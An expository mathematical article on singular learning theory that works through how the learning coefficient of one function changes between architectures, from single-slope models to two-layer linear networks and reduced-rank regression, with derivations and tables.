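# How one function gets different learning coefficients in different architectures, with worked examples

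## What the learning coefficient measures and why it depends on the architecture

The learning coefficient, written λ, measures how complex a solution is for a model that learns by Bayes' rule. It comes from singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many settings of the parameters give the same predictions. Neural networks are the best-known example. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) also lists normal mixtures, hidden Markov models and, in general, any model with layers or hidden variables. The number of parameters is a poor guide to the complexity of such models, so the learning coefficient is used instead.

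The architecture of a model is the rule that turns a list of weights into a function, also called the parameter-function map. In a network, it is set by the number of layers, their widths, the activation, any constraints on the weights and any sharing of weights between layers. Two architectures can compute the same function but give it different values of λ because their parameter-function maps differ. One may compute the function at only a single setting of the weights, while the other computes it on a surface of settings. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over weights, so it puts more probability near the function in one architecture than in the other.

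Few exact values of λ are known. *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) describes computing λ exactly as generally impossible in realistic machine learning. For large networks, researchers instead estimate λ by sampling. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) built an estimator that runs on networks of up to 100 million parameters. They checked it on deep linear networks because these have an exact formula for λ.

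### The Bayesian set-up

The data are n pairs of an input x and an output y. The inputs come from a fixed distribution, and each output is a true function f₀(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. The model is y = f(x, w) plus noise with the same distribution, where w is a list of d weights in some bounded region. A prior density φ(w) describes the learner's beliefs about the weights before it sees any data. The posterior density is φ(w) times the probability density of the observed outputs under the model with weights w, rescaled so that it integrates to 1.

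The loss gap K(w) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model with weights w, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. With Gaussian noise it reduces to a squared error:

K(w) = ½ · (average over inputs x of |f(x, w) − f₀(x)|²)

When the noise has variance σ², the ½ becomes 1/(2σ²) (Graziani, 2026, *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*). K is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the weights that compute f₀. The set of all these weights is the fibre of f₀. The fibre is a single point in linear regression with independent inputs, but in a neural network it is usually a curve or a surface, often one that crosses itself.

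### Two definitions of λ

The more intuitive definition counts weights that are nearly right. Let V(ε) be the prior mass of all weights with K(w) < ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, this mass follows a rule that Lau and colleagues take as their definition:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a positive constant, λ is a positive rational number and m, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. A small λ means that V(ε) shrinks slowly as ε decreases, so a lot of prior mass lies close to the truth. When m = 1, specifying a set of good enough weights takes about λ more bits each time an already small tolerance ε is halved.

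The other definition uses the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

The integral converges when z has a positive real part, and it extends to the rest of the complex plane except for isolated poles at negative rational numbers. The largest pole is at z = −λ and has order m.

For a single weight w with K = w^(2k) and a uniform prior between −1 and 1, K < ε exactly when |w| < ε^(1/(2k)). So V(ε) = ε^(1/(2k)), and the volume rule gives λ = 1/(2k). The zeta function is the integral of w^(2kz) from 0 to 1, which equals 1/(2kz + 1). Its only pole is at z = −1/(2k), which gives the same λ. The table adds a case with two weights, each uniform between −1 and 1, in which a logarithm appears.

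| K(w) | V(ε) | ζ(z) | λ | m | V at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | ε^(1/2) | 1/(2z + 1) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.010 |
| w⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/(4z + 1) | 1/4 | 1 | 0.100 |
| w₁²w₂² | ε^(1/2) · (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 1/(2z + 1)² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.056 |

This agreement holds in general. The zeta function is the integral of t^z against the prior mass that lies at K = t, so if V(t) = t^λ for t up to 1, then ζ(z) = λ/(z + λ), which has a pole at z = −λ. Each extra factor of log 1/t in V raises the order of the pole by one. *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (Lin, 2010) gives the full argument, in which the zeta function is the Mellin transform of the density of K under the prior and the Bayesian evidence is the Laplace transform of the same density.

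Both definitions also work near a single setting of the weights. When V(ε) is restricted to a small ball around a point w* of the fibre, its exponent is the local learning coefficient at w*. The global λ is the smallest local value on the fibre, because the region with the smallest exponent holds nearly all the mass as ε shrinks. Lin proves that this minimum exists whenever the region of weights is closed and bounded. For K = w⁴(w − 1)², the local values are 1/4 at w = 0 and 1/2 at w = 1, so the global value is 1/4. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the good region around 0 is about a hundred times wider than the one around 1. If several points share the smallest λ, the global m is the largest m among them. The fibre of w₁²w₂² consists of the two axes, where λ = 1/2 everywhere but m = 2 only at the origin, so the global m is 2.

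### What λ does to the free energy

The free energy F is minus the log of the probability that the model gives the data after averaging over the prior. Lower is better. Watanabe states the expansion on which most uses of λ rest:

F = n·L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + bounded terms

Here w₀ is a best setting of the weights, and L_n(w₀) is its loss on the data, the average negative log probability per data point. The last term is random, but its distribution converges to a fixed one as n grows.

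A rough derivation shows where λ comes in. Taking the loss at w₀ out of the average leaves approximately the integral of e^(−nK(w)) against the prior. Since e^(−nK(w)) is near 1 where K is far below 1/n and near 0 where K is far above it, the integral is about V(1/n), which is n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1) up to a constant factor. Its negative log gives the two middle terms. This derivation replaces the loss gap on the sample with its average K, and the resulting random error changes only the bounded part.

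At n = 10,000, lowering λ from 1 to 1/2 lowers F by about 4.6, which makes the data 100 times more probable under the model.

The theorem requires the log-likelihood ratio between the truth and the model to be an analytic function of the weights (one with a convergent power series), and its second moment to stay below a constant multiple of K. For Gaussian noise, Graziani finds that this second moment is exactly K(2 + K), so the second condition holds on any bounded region of weights. The first condition holds for linear, polynomial and tanh networks, but ReLU networks need separate treatment because ReLU has a kink.

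In a regular model, exactly one setting of the weights is right, and K has a nondegenerate minimum there, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. In suitable coordinates, K is w₁² + … + w_d² near this minimum, up to smaller terms. The points where K < ε therefore form roughly a d-dimensional ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Hence λ = d/2 and m = 1, provided the prior is positive at the minimum and the minimum is not on the edge of the parameter region. Substituting these values into the expansion gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the classical score with a penalty of ½ log n per parameter.

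The correction can matter even when n is small. Lin fitted a model with a hidden variable and nine parameters to a table of 132 schizophrenic patients, sorted by length of stay and by how often relatives visited. The exact log probability of the data is −273.19. The BIC with d = 9 gives −280.80. Using λ = 7/2 instead of 9/2 gives −275.92, which removes nearly two thirds of the error. To get 7/2, Lin had to treat the best-fitting distribution as the true one, which Lin concedes is simplistic.

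### What counts as the same function

In a regular model, λ depends only on the number of parameters. In general it depends on the model, the true distribution and the prior, so a comparison between architectures has to hold everything else fixed. Here, "the same function in two architectures" means that both compute f₀ on every input, with the same input distribution and noise. Each architecture's prior is positive on its whole fibre, and λ is the smallest local learning coefficient on that fibre.

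The definition includes the input distribution because that distribution determines which functions can be distinguished from the data. Suppose the model is w₁x + w₂x² and the true function is zero. If x ranges over an interval, K is zero only when both weights are zero, and λ = 1. If x takes only the values 0 and 1, the data determine only the sum w₁ + w₂, and λ falls to 1/2. Changing the noise level only multiplies K by a constant, so it doesn't change λ.

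Aoyagi (2025) proves in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* that λ and m do not depend on the prior at any point where it is positive. Near such a point the prior lies between two positive constants, so it changes V(ε) only by a bounded factor, which does not affect the exponent. A prior that vanishes on the fibre does change the exponent. For K = w² with prior density |w| between −1 and 1, V(ε) = ε, so λ is 1, whereas a flat prior gives 1/2. If the prior vanished on the fibre in only one of the architectures being compared, the comparison would wrongly attribute the prior's effect on λ to the architecture.

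The boundary of the allowed region can have a similar effect. Lin computes the threshold of xy² at the origin and gets 2/3 on the wedge 0 ≤ x ≤ y but 1/2 on the wedge 0 ≤ y ≤ x. The comparisons therefore assume that the weights setting the minimum lie in the interior of the region, unless a constraint such as w ≥ 0 is part of the architecture.

Two architectures can express exactly the same set of functions, as y = wx and y = w₁w₂x do. In that case, no amount of data could show which architecture produced it, and the two differ only in the prior over functions that each induces. V(ε) is then the probability that a function drawn from this induced prior is within ε of f₀, and a smaller λ means that the prior is more sharply concentrated around f₀.

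When the architectures express different sets of functions that both contain f₀, λ also reflects how many other functions surround f₀ in each architecture. Even so, a more expressive architecture can have a smaller λ. For example, y = w₁³x + w₂³x² can express every function that y = wx can, as well as others. At the zero function, its loss gap behaves like w₁⁶ + w₂⁶, which gives λ = 1/3, compared with 1/2 for y = wx. The extra functions raise λ, but cubing the weights lowers it by more.

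### Four rules for calculating λ

Before applying the rules, we can replace K with a simpler function if K lies between two positive multiples of that function, because both then have the same λ and m. For models that are polynomial in the input, Aoyagi uses this to replace K with the sum of squared differences between the model's coefficients and the true ones, provided the input density is positive. The calculation then no longer involves the inputs.

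Suppose that near a point of the fibre K is a product of powers, w₁^(2k₁) · … · w_d^(2k_d), and the prior density behaves like |w₁|^(h₁) · … · |w_d|^(h_d), both up to positive factors. Then λ is the smallest of the numbers (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is how many of them equal that minimum. For K = w₁²w₂⁴ and a flat prior, the numbers are 1/2 and 1/4, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

Few loss gaps start in this form, but a theorem of Hironaka guarantees that a change of coordinates, possibly using several overlapping patches, can bring any analytic K into it. The change of coordinates multiplies volume by a factor that supplies the exponents h. For K = w₁² + w₂², put w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂. Then K = u₁²(1 + u₂²), the volume factor is |u₁|, and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the value for a regular model with two weights. Watanabe does the same for K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, the loss gap of a small network with three weights.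 The calculation uses four patches and gives λ = 3/4, half the value for a regular model with three weights.

**Sums.** If K = K₁ + K₂ and the two parts use separate weights, their values of λ add. For K = w₁² + w₂⁴, λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. This is because the integral of e^(−nK) splits into a product of two integrals, so the free energies add. If the parts have multiplicities m₁ and m₂, the sum has multiplicity m₁ + m₂ − 1. Lin proves this rule and the next one for priors that also split between the two sets of weights.

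**Products.** If K = K₁ · K₂ and the factors use separate weights, λ is the smaller of the two factors' values, and the multiplicities add if there is a tie. For K = (w₁² + w₂²) · w₃², λ is the smaller of 1 and 1/2, which is 1/2. The rule holds because the zeta function of K is the product of the factors' zeta functions, so its pole closest to zero comes from the factor with the smaller λ. The rule can fail if the factors share a weight. For example, w² · w² = w⁴ has λ = 1/4, while w₁² · w₂² has λ = 1/2.

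λ is at most half the codimension of the fibre, which is the number of independent equations needed to define the fibre in weight space. For K = w₁² + w₂² in a model with ten weights, the fibre has codimension 2 and λ = 1, so λ equals the bound. The bound holds because K is smooth, never negative and zero on the fibre, so it grows at most like the squared distance from the fibre. Every weight setting within roughly √ε of the fibre therefore has K < ε, and a tube of that radius has a volume proportional to ε raised to half the codimension. If the fibre has pieces of different dimensions, the piece with the highest dimension gives the tightest bound.

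Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi interpret the gap between λ and this bound as a measure of how bad the singularities are. In Watanabe's example with three weights, the fibre consists of two crossing lines, so its codimension is 2. The bound is therefore 1, while λ is 3/4. For w⁴, the bound is 1/2 and λ is 1/4.

Values of λ copied from one paper to another can be wrong by a factor of two, because authors apply its algebraic name, the real log canonical threshold, to different objects. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi take the threshold of K, and Aoyagi takes that of a sum of squares, which is equivalent. Lin takes the threshold of the functions that appear squared inside K, which is 2λ, and Graziani follows Lin but then halves the result. For example, when K = w², the threshold of K is 1/2 and the threshold of w is 1. Lin also writes the zeta function with K^(−z), so λ is the smallest positive pole.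 Every λ given here is the threshold of K.

### When a change of weights can change λ

A smooth change of weights with a smooth inverse does not change λ, as Lau and colleagues prove, because near any given point it rescales volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. Only a map that folds or flattens weight space can make λ differ between architectures.

Graziani makes this precise for networks with polynomial activations. Let k be the dimension of the set of functions that the network can express. The derivative of the parameter-function map has rank k at almost every setting of the weights, so small changes to the weights can move the function in k independent directions. If the rank is k at every point of the fibre, then λ = k/2 and m = 1. This holds even at functions where the set of expressible functions crosses itself, where one might expect a lower λ.

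Two such architectures that express the same set of functions also have the same k, so they can have different values of λ only at a function whose fibre, in at least one of them, contains weights where the rank drops. Lin shows that at such a point inside the region, the local learning coefficient is at most (d + r)/4, where d is the number of weights and r is the rank at that point. The drop can affect λ at a single function without affecting it at any nearby function. In Graziani's smallest example, a network with two weights that computes b·a^p·x^p for a fixed power p of at least 2, λ is 1/(2p) at the zero function and 1/2 at every other function the network can compute with weights inside the region.

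## One number written as a weight, a product, a power or a sum of squares

The smallest model in which the architecture can affect λ has one input x, one output y and one slope θ:

y = θx + noise

The architectures below all compute functions of this form. They differ only in how their weights produce θ, which may be a single weight a, a product ab, a longer product, a power a^k or a sum of squares a² + b² + c².

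If the true slope is θ₀, the loss gap K is (θ − θ₀)² times half the average of x². This constant factor does not affect λ, so we can scale the inputs to make it 1. Then K < ε exactly when θ lies within δ = √ε of θ₀. We give each weight a uniform prior between −1 and 1, so V(ε) is the probability that randomly drawn weights give a slope within δ of θ₀. Since δ = √ε, a volume that shrinks like δ^s gives λ = s/2.

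### Slopes other than zero

When θ₀ is not zero, the rank condition from the previous section gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1 for every architecture. With a single slope, the condition only requires the gradient of θ with respect to the weights to be nonzero everywhere on the fibre. The good weights then form a layer of thickness proportional to δ around the fibre. *Useful Facts about RLCT* (Lin, 2012) proves the corresponding rule for fibres defined by several polynomial equations with independent gradients.

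The gradient of ab is (b, a), which is zero only when both weights are zero. The gradient of a longer product is zero only where at least two factors are zero. For a^k with k ≥ 2 and for a² + b² + c², it is zero only when every weight is zero. In all of these places the slope itself is zero, so the condition holds at every other slope. (The true slope should also have absolute value below 1, so that the fibre passes through the interior of the allowed region.)

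### Slope zero

**One weight.** For θ = a, the probability that |a| < δ is δ, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1, as at any other slope.

**A product of two weights.** For θ = ab, first fix a. If |a| ≤ δ, every b is good enough. Otherwise |b| must be below δ/|a|, which has probability δ/|a|. Averaging over a gives

V = δ + δ · ∫ from δ to 1 of (1/a) da = δ(1 + log 1/δ)

The exponent is the same as for one weight, but the logarithm raises m to 2.

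**A product of L weights.** If a is uniform between −1 and 1, then −log|a| has an exponential distribution with mean 1. For θ = a₁a₂···a_L, −log|θ| is therefore a sum of L independent exponential variables. The slope is within δ of zero when this sum exceeds T = log 1/δ, and the standard formula for that probability is

V = δ · (1 + T + T²/2! + … + T^(L−1)/(L−1)!)

The last term dominates as δ shrinks, so λ = 1/2 and m = L. The fibre consists of the L hyperplanes on which one factor is zero. Its codimension is 1, so λ is half the codimension. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove that this relation holds for products of matrices of any size.

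**A power.** For θ = a^k, the loss gap is the earlier example K = w^(2k), so V = δ^(1/k), λ = 1/(2k) and m = 1. When k is even, the model can't represent negative slopes, but the calculation at zero is the same.

**A sum of three squares.** For θ = a² + b² + c², the good weights form a ball of radius √δ. Its volume is (4/3)πδ^(3/2), and the cube of allowed weights has volume 8, so V = (π/6)δ^(3/2) and λ = 3/4. In polar coordinates, K = r⁴ and the volume factor is r², so again λ = (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4.

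| θ | V(ε) at slope zero | V at ε = 0.0001 | λ, m at slope zero | λ, m at other slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | δ | 0.010 | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 |
| ab | δ(1 + T) | 0.056 | 1/2, 2 | 1/2, 1 |
| a₁a₂···a_L | δ(1 + T + … + T^(L−1)/(L−1)!) | 0.162 for L = 3 | 1/2, L | 1/2, 1 |
| a^k | δ^(1/k) | 0.100 for k = 2; 0.215 for k = 3 | 1/(2k), 1 | 1/2, 1 (only positive slopes if k is even) |
| a² + b² + c² | (π/6)δ^(3/2) | 0.0005 | 3/4, 1 | 1/2, 1 (only positive slopes) |

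A theorem of Lin on maps built from products of powers confirms the entries for products and powers. For a single product of powers, it gives λ = 1/2 at every nonzero value. At zero, it agrees with the earlier rule that the largest exponent determines λ.

The rule also covers mixed cases. For θ = a²b, it gives λ = 1/4 and m = 1, and direct integration confirms this with V = 2√δ − δ. Using a weight twice therefore lowers λ at zero, whereas adding a new weight to the product raises only m. Networks that share weights between layers show the same effect on a larger scale.

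Ranking the architectures by λ alone can give the wrong order for their prior mass near slope zero at a fixed ε. The product of three weights has a larger λ than the square a², yet at ε = 0.0001 its prior mass near slope zero is 0.162, compared with 0.100 for the square. The square has more mass only when ε is below about one millionth. With ten factors, 98% of the prior mass lies within 0.01 of slope zero, although λ is still 1/2.

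### The density that each architecture puts on the slope

All these results follow from the probability density p(θ) of the slope when the weights are drawn at random. This density depends on the architecture. V(ε) is the area under p between θ₀ − δ and θ₀ + δ. If p behaves like |θ − θ₀|^(s−1) near θ₀, this area is proportional to δ^s, so λ = s/2. An extra factor of (log 1/|θ − θ₀|)^(m−1) in the density produces the same power of the logarithm in V, so the multiplicity is m.

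The densities follow from the volumes by differentiation. When θ can have either sign, each side of zero gets half of the probability. For slopes between −1 and 1, or between 0 and 1 where negative slopes are impossible, they are:

- θ = a: p = 1/2, a flat density, so s = 1 and λ = 1/2.
- θ = ab: p = ½ log(1/|θ|). This goes to infinity at zero, but more slowly than any power, so s = 1 and m = 2.
- θ = a₁a₂···a_L: p = ½ (log 1/|θ|)^(L−1)/(L−1)!, so s = 1 and m = L.
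- θ = a^k: p is proportional to |θ|^(1/k − 1), so s = 1/k and λ = 1/(2k).
- θ = a² + b² + c²: p = (π/4)θ^(1/2), which falls to zero at slope zero, so s = 3/2 and λ = 3/4.

At any other slope between these limits, each density is finite and positive. It is nearly constant, like the flat density, over a short enough interval around that slope, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

*Integrability of pushforward measures by analytic maps* (Glazer, Hendel and Sodin, 2022) states the theorem behind this pattern, taken from earlier work by Igusa and others. The theorem covers any nonconstant analytic function of the weights. If zero is the function's only critical value, its density near zero is a series of terms of the form |θ|^(s−1)(log|θ|)^(m−1). So the leading term is in general a power times a whole-number power of a logarithm, as in the simple formulas above.

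Glazer and colleagues also relate λ to how fast the density p goes to infinity. In terms of λ, their result is that p^q has a finite integral near zero for every q below 1/(1 − 2λ) when λ < 1/2, and for every q when λ ≥ 1/2. For θ = a³, λ is 1/6 and the limit is q = 3/2. This matches the density, since |θ|^(−2q/3) has a finite integral near zero only when q < 3/2. When p goes to infinity only through the logarithms that come from products, p^q has a finite integral near zero for every q, which is another way to see that these logarithms leave λ at 1/2.

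### Why the density rises or falls at zero

The density p at a given slope is also the integral, over the fibre of that slope, of the prior density divided by the length of the gradient of θ. A larger fibre raises p because more weight settings give the slope. A smaller gradient also raises p because the weights can move further from the fibre before the slope changes by δ.

For θ = ab, the length of the gradient is √(a² + b²), the distance from the origin. *Implicit Regularization in Variational Bayesian Matrix Factorization* (Nakajima and Sugiyama, 2010) draws the fibres of this model. The fibre of zero consists of the two axes, and every other fibre is a hyperbola. As θ approaches zero, the hyperbola passes closer to the origin, where the gradient is small, and this produces the logarithm.

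They also find that the Jeffreys prior for this model, a standard choice for a learner with no prior information, is proportional to √(a² + b²). This factor cancels the gradient in the formula. If we restrict the prior to the square of allowed weights, p(θ) becomes proportional to the length of the fibre inside the square, which tends to 4 as the slope approaches zero. The logarithm therefore disappears, and m falls to 1 while λ stays at 1/2.

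With a sum of squares, the fibre shrinks as well. For three squares, the fibre of a positive slope θ is a sphere of radius √θ, with area 4πθ, and the gradient on it has length 2√θ. As θ goes to zero, the area shrinks faster than the gradient, so the ratio of area to gradient length falls like √θ. In a model with j squares, the same calculation gives a density proportional to θ^(j/2 − 1) and λ = j/4 at slope zero. One square gives 1/4, two give 1/2 and three give 3/4. Glazer and colleagues use the first two cases as an example, since the density is unbounded for one square but bounded for a sum of two.

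With three squares, slope zero has a higher λ than any positive slope, even though it looks like the simplest function in the model. Only one setting of the three weights gives slope zero, whereas a sphere of settings gives each small positive slope. With powers, zero has the lower λ.

The reversal requires zero to be at the edge of the range of possible slopes. If the model can produce slopes on both sides of θ₀, the fibre of θ₀ must separate the weights that give larger slopes from those that give smaller ones. Only a set of codimension 1 can do this, and λ is at most half the codimension, so λ can't exceed 1/2. For example, changing one sign gives θ = a² + b² − c², whose fibre at zero is a cone, and λ returns to 1/2. With two squares, θ = a² − b² equals (a − b)(a + b), a product of two weights in rotated coordinates, so at slope zero it has λ = 1/2 and m = 2, like ab.

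The reversal also occurs without squares. Lin considers two weights, a and b, that must both be at least zero. Then a + b = 0 holds only at the corner of the region, and λ is 1. The equation a − b = 0 holds along a line, and λ is 1/2. In a model with θ = a + b and this constraint, slope zero therefore has λ = 1, while small positive slopes have λ = 1/2.

### A change of weights as a change of prior

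The architectures θ = a, θ = ab and θ = a³ can all produce any slope between −1 and 1, so they differ only in the prior p(θ) that each induces on functions. For example, using θ = a³ with a flat prior on a is the same as using θ = a with prior density |θ|^(−2/3)/6.

Such a change of prior can alter λ despite Aoyagi's result on positive priors, because |θ|^(−2/3) goes to infinity at zero. In these one-slope models, λ differs from 1/2 only where p(θ) goes to zero or infinity like a power of |θ|. A prior on the weights can bring λ back to 1/2 only if it also goes to zero or infinity. For example, with θ = a³, a prior proportional to a² makes the density of θ flat again, and the rule for powers gives λ = (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2.

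The total probability is always 1, so extra density near zero means less density elsewhere. The density for a³ exceeds the flat value of 1/2 only when |θ| is below about 0.19, and at θ = 0.5 it is about 0.26. A difference like this changes the free energy by a constant but does not affect λ.

Even a logarithm in the prior visibly changes estimates. Nakajima and Sugiyama took the model θ = ab and gave each weight an almost flat prior, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 100. The learner sees θ once, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. For observations of 0, 1 and 2, the posterior means of θ are 0, 0.92 and 1.93. With a flat prior on θ, they would equal the observations.

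The induced density explains these numbers. For slopes of this size, it is proportional to about 9.3 − log|θ|. Multiplying this by the likelihood and taking the mean gives 0.92 and 1.93 again. The priors on the weights are almost flat, so the pull towards zero comes from the product form.

*Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Matrix Factorization* (Nakajima and Sugiyama, 2011) calls this effect model-induced regularization and studies it mainly in variational Bayes, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution in which a and b are independent. In the same example, variational Bayes gives estimates of 0, 0 and 1.5. Most of this shrinkage comes from the approximation, since the exact posterior means move by less than 0.1.

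The density also shows why λ alone can be misleading when the true slope is close to zero. For θ = a³, λ is 1/2 at a true slope of 0.001, just as it is at 0.5. But p(0.001) is about 17, compared with 1/2 for a flat density, so for δ far below 0.001, V is about 33δ, instead of δ for a single weight. For δ far above 0.001, the interval around the true slope also contains zero, and V is close to δ^(1/3), as if the true slope were zero. Since the free energy depends on V at ε = 1/n, it grows roughly as (1/6) log n until n approaches a million, and its growth approaches ½ log n only beyond that.

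## A matrix in one layer or two

With several inputs and outputs, the slope θ becomes a matrix. A linear map from M inputs to N outputs is a matrix C with N rows and M columns. The simplest architecture uses the entries of C as its weights:

y = Cx + noise

A network with one hidden layer of H linear units computes the same kind of function in two steps:

y = BAx + noise

Here A has H rows and M columns, and B has N rows and H columns. Statisticians call this model reduced-rank regression, because the rank of BA (the number of independent directions in its output) can't exceed H. If H is at least the smaller of M and N, both architectures can express every linear map.

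Let C₀ be the true map. If the inputs span the input space, we can again replace K with a sum of squares: the squared entries of C − C₀ for one layer, or of BA − C₀ for two.

The one-layer architecture is a regular model, with λ = MN/2 and m = 1 for every C₀. For three inputs and three outputs, λ is 4.5. With two layers, λ depends on H and the rank r of the true map.

### Counting equations for the zero map

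The fibre of the zero map is the set of all matrix pairs with BA = 0. With one hidden unit, A is a single row a and B is a single column b. Each entry of BA is an entry of b times an entry of a, so the sum of the squared entries is |a|² · |b|². By the rule for products, λ is the smaller of M/2 and N/2, with m = 2 if M = N. With three inputs and three outputs, λ is 1.5. The product ab from the one-slope models is the case M = N = 1.

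With more hidden units, the fibre has several pieces, one for each possible rank s of A. Two conditions define each piece:

- A must have rank s. This takes (H − s)(M − s) equations. Once s independent rows and s independent columns are known, they determine the other (H − s)(M − s) entries.
- B must vanish on the image of A, which is the set of hidden-layer vectors that A can produce. The image has s dimensions, and B has N outputs, so this takes sN equations.

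The codimension of the piece is therefore

c(s) = (H − s)(M − s) + sN

For M = N = H = 3, the four pieces give:

| Rank s of A | Equations for A | Equations for B | c(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The smallest count is 7, so λ is at most 3.5. Setting the free matrix to zero takes all nine equations. With two layers, it takes fewer equations for each matrix to lose some rank than for either to be zero.

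Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi proved that this upper bound is exact for products of matrices. Extending the calculation for θ = ab to matrices shows why. The singular values of A are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. For BA to lie within δ of zero, B must be smaller than about δ/σ on a direction that A stretches by σ. When σ is above δ, the probability that this holds for all N outputs is of order (δ/σ)^N. When σ is below δ, B is unrestricted in that direction.

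The prior probability that H − s or M − s singular values (whichever is fewer) are all below δ is of order δ^((H−s)(M−s)). If the other s singular values are of order 1, B contributes a further factor of δ^(sN). So the matrices near piece s contribute a volume of order δ^(c(s)), and the piece with the smallest c(s) dominates. Since δ = √ε, λ is half the smallest c(s). When two neighbouring values of s tie for the smallest c(s), one singular value can have any size between δ and 1 without changing the order of the volume. Integrating over its size produces a factor of log(1/δ), so m is 2. In the three-by-three example, V is of order δ⁷ log(1/δ), compared with δ⁹ for the free matrix.

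The weight settings that give the zero map don't all have the same local learning coefficient. In the three-by-three example, if B is invertible then A must be zero. All nine entries of A then contribute, so the local value is 4.5. The same holds with A and B exchanged. At every other setting in the fibre, including A = B = 0, the local value is 3.5. The formula for the global λ doesn't show which settings attain the minimum. These differences matter for *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark that uses linear networks with known coefficients to test methods of sampling from the posterior near one setting. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) uses the local values to derive bounds on the prediction error of reduced-rank regression, and the bounds differ between settings that fit equally well.

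### Maps of higher rank

A true map C₀ of rank r reduces to the zero map of a smaller network. In suitable coordinates for the inputs and outputs, C₀ has r ones at the start of its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The product BA has r(M + N − r) entries in its first r rows or first r columns. Near any setting in the fibre, small changes to the weights can move all these entries independently. They therefore behave like the weights of a regular model, and each adds 1/2 to λ.

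Eliminating these rows and columns, as in solving a system of linear equations, leaves a block with N − r rows and M − r columns that must be zero. Since C₀ already takes up r directions in the hidden layer, this block is the product of two matrices with only H − r hidden units between them. The two parts use separate coordinates, so their values of λ add:

λ for rank r = r(M + N − r)/2 + λ for the zero map with sizes M − r, N − r and H − r

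For M = N = H = 3 and r = 1, the first part is 5/2. The second part is the zero map with two inputs, two outputs and two hidden units. Its counts for s = 0, 1 and 2 are 4, 3 and 4, so it adds half the smallest, 3/2, and λ is 4. For r = 2, the first part is 4 and the remaining part is a single product ab, which adds 1/2 and has m = 2, so λ is 4.5. For r = 3, nothing remains after the first part, and λ is again 4.5.

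### The formula and its four cases

Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe found λ for every combination of sizes in 2005. Aoyagi (2008), in *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory*, gives the result both as an optimisation over s and as four explicit cases. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, list the cases in a more compact form, together with the multiplicities:

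| Case | Condition | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, even | None of the conditions below holds, and M + N + H + r is even | MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8 | 1 |
| 1, odd | None of the conditions below holds, and M + N + H + r is odd | MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8 + 1/8 | 2 |
| 2 | M + r > N + H | (HN − Hr + Mr)/2 | 1 |
| 3 | N + r > M + H | (HM − Hr + Nr)/2 | 1 |
| 4 | H + r > M + N | MN/2 | 1 |

The cases follow from the shape of c(s). For the zero map, c(s) is a parabola with its lowest point at s = (H + M − N)/2. In case 1, this point lies within the range of possible ranks. If it is a whole number, one piece of the fibre has the smallest codimension. If it is halfway between two whole numbers, two pieces share the smallest codimension, which explains the extra 1/8 and the multiplicity of 2.

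In the other cases, the lowest point lies outside the range, so the best s is at one end. When the inputs outnumber the outputs and hidden units together (case 2), the way to get zero with the fewest equations is to set B = 0, which takes HN equations. When the outputs outnumber the inputs and hidden units together (case 3), the way with the fewest is to set A = 0, which takes HM. When the hidden units outnumber the inputs and outputs together (case 4), A keeps its full rank M and B vanishes on the image of A, which takes MN. For a map of rank r, the same comparisons apply after subtracting r from each of M, N and H.

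*Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) calculates the learning coefficient for a special case of reduced-rank regression by a different method and gets the same value.

For the zero map, the formula in case 1 is symmetric in M, N and H, and permuting these sizes turns cases 2 to 4 into one another. So a network with three inputs, one hidden unit and three outputs has the same λ at zero as a network with one input, three hidden units and three outputs. That λ is 1.5, although the first network has 6 weights and the second has 12.

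### Three inputs and three outputs

The formula gives the following values of λ for maps from three inputs to three outputs. The multiplicity is 1 unless otherwise noted, and a dash means the network can't express a map of that rank.

| Architecture | Number of weights | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free matrix | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| H = 1 | 6 | 1.5 (m = 2) | 2.5 | – | – |
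| H = 2 | 12 | 2.5 | 3.5 (m = 2) | 4 | – |
| H = 3 | 18 | 3.5 (m = 2) | 4 | 4.5 (m = 2) | 4.5 |
| H = 4 | 24 | 4 | 4.5 (m = 2) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| H = 5 | 30 | 4.5 (m = 2) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| H = 6 or more | 36 or more | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The free matrix is best compared with the network with H = 3, because both can express every three-by-three map. The second layer doubles the number of weights but never raises λ. It lowers λ by 1 for the zero map and by 1/2 for maps of rank 1. For maps of rank 2, λ stays the same but the multiplicity rises, and for invertible maps neither changes.

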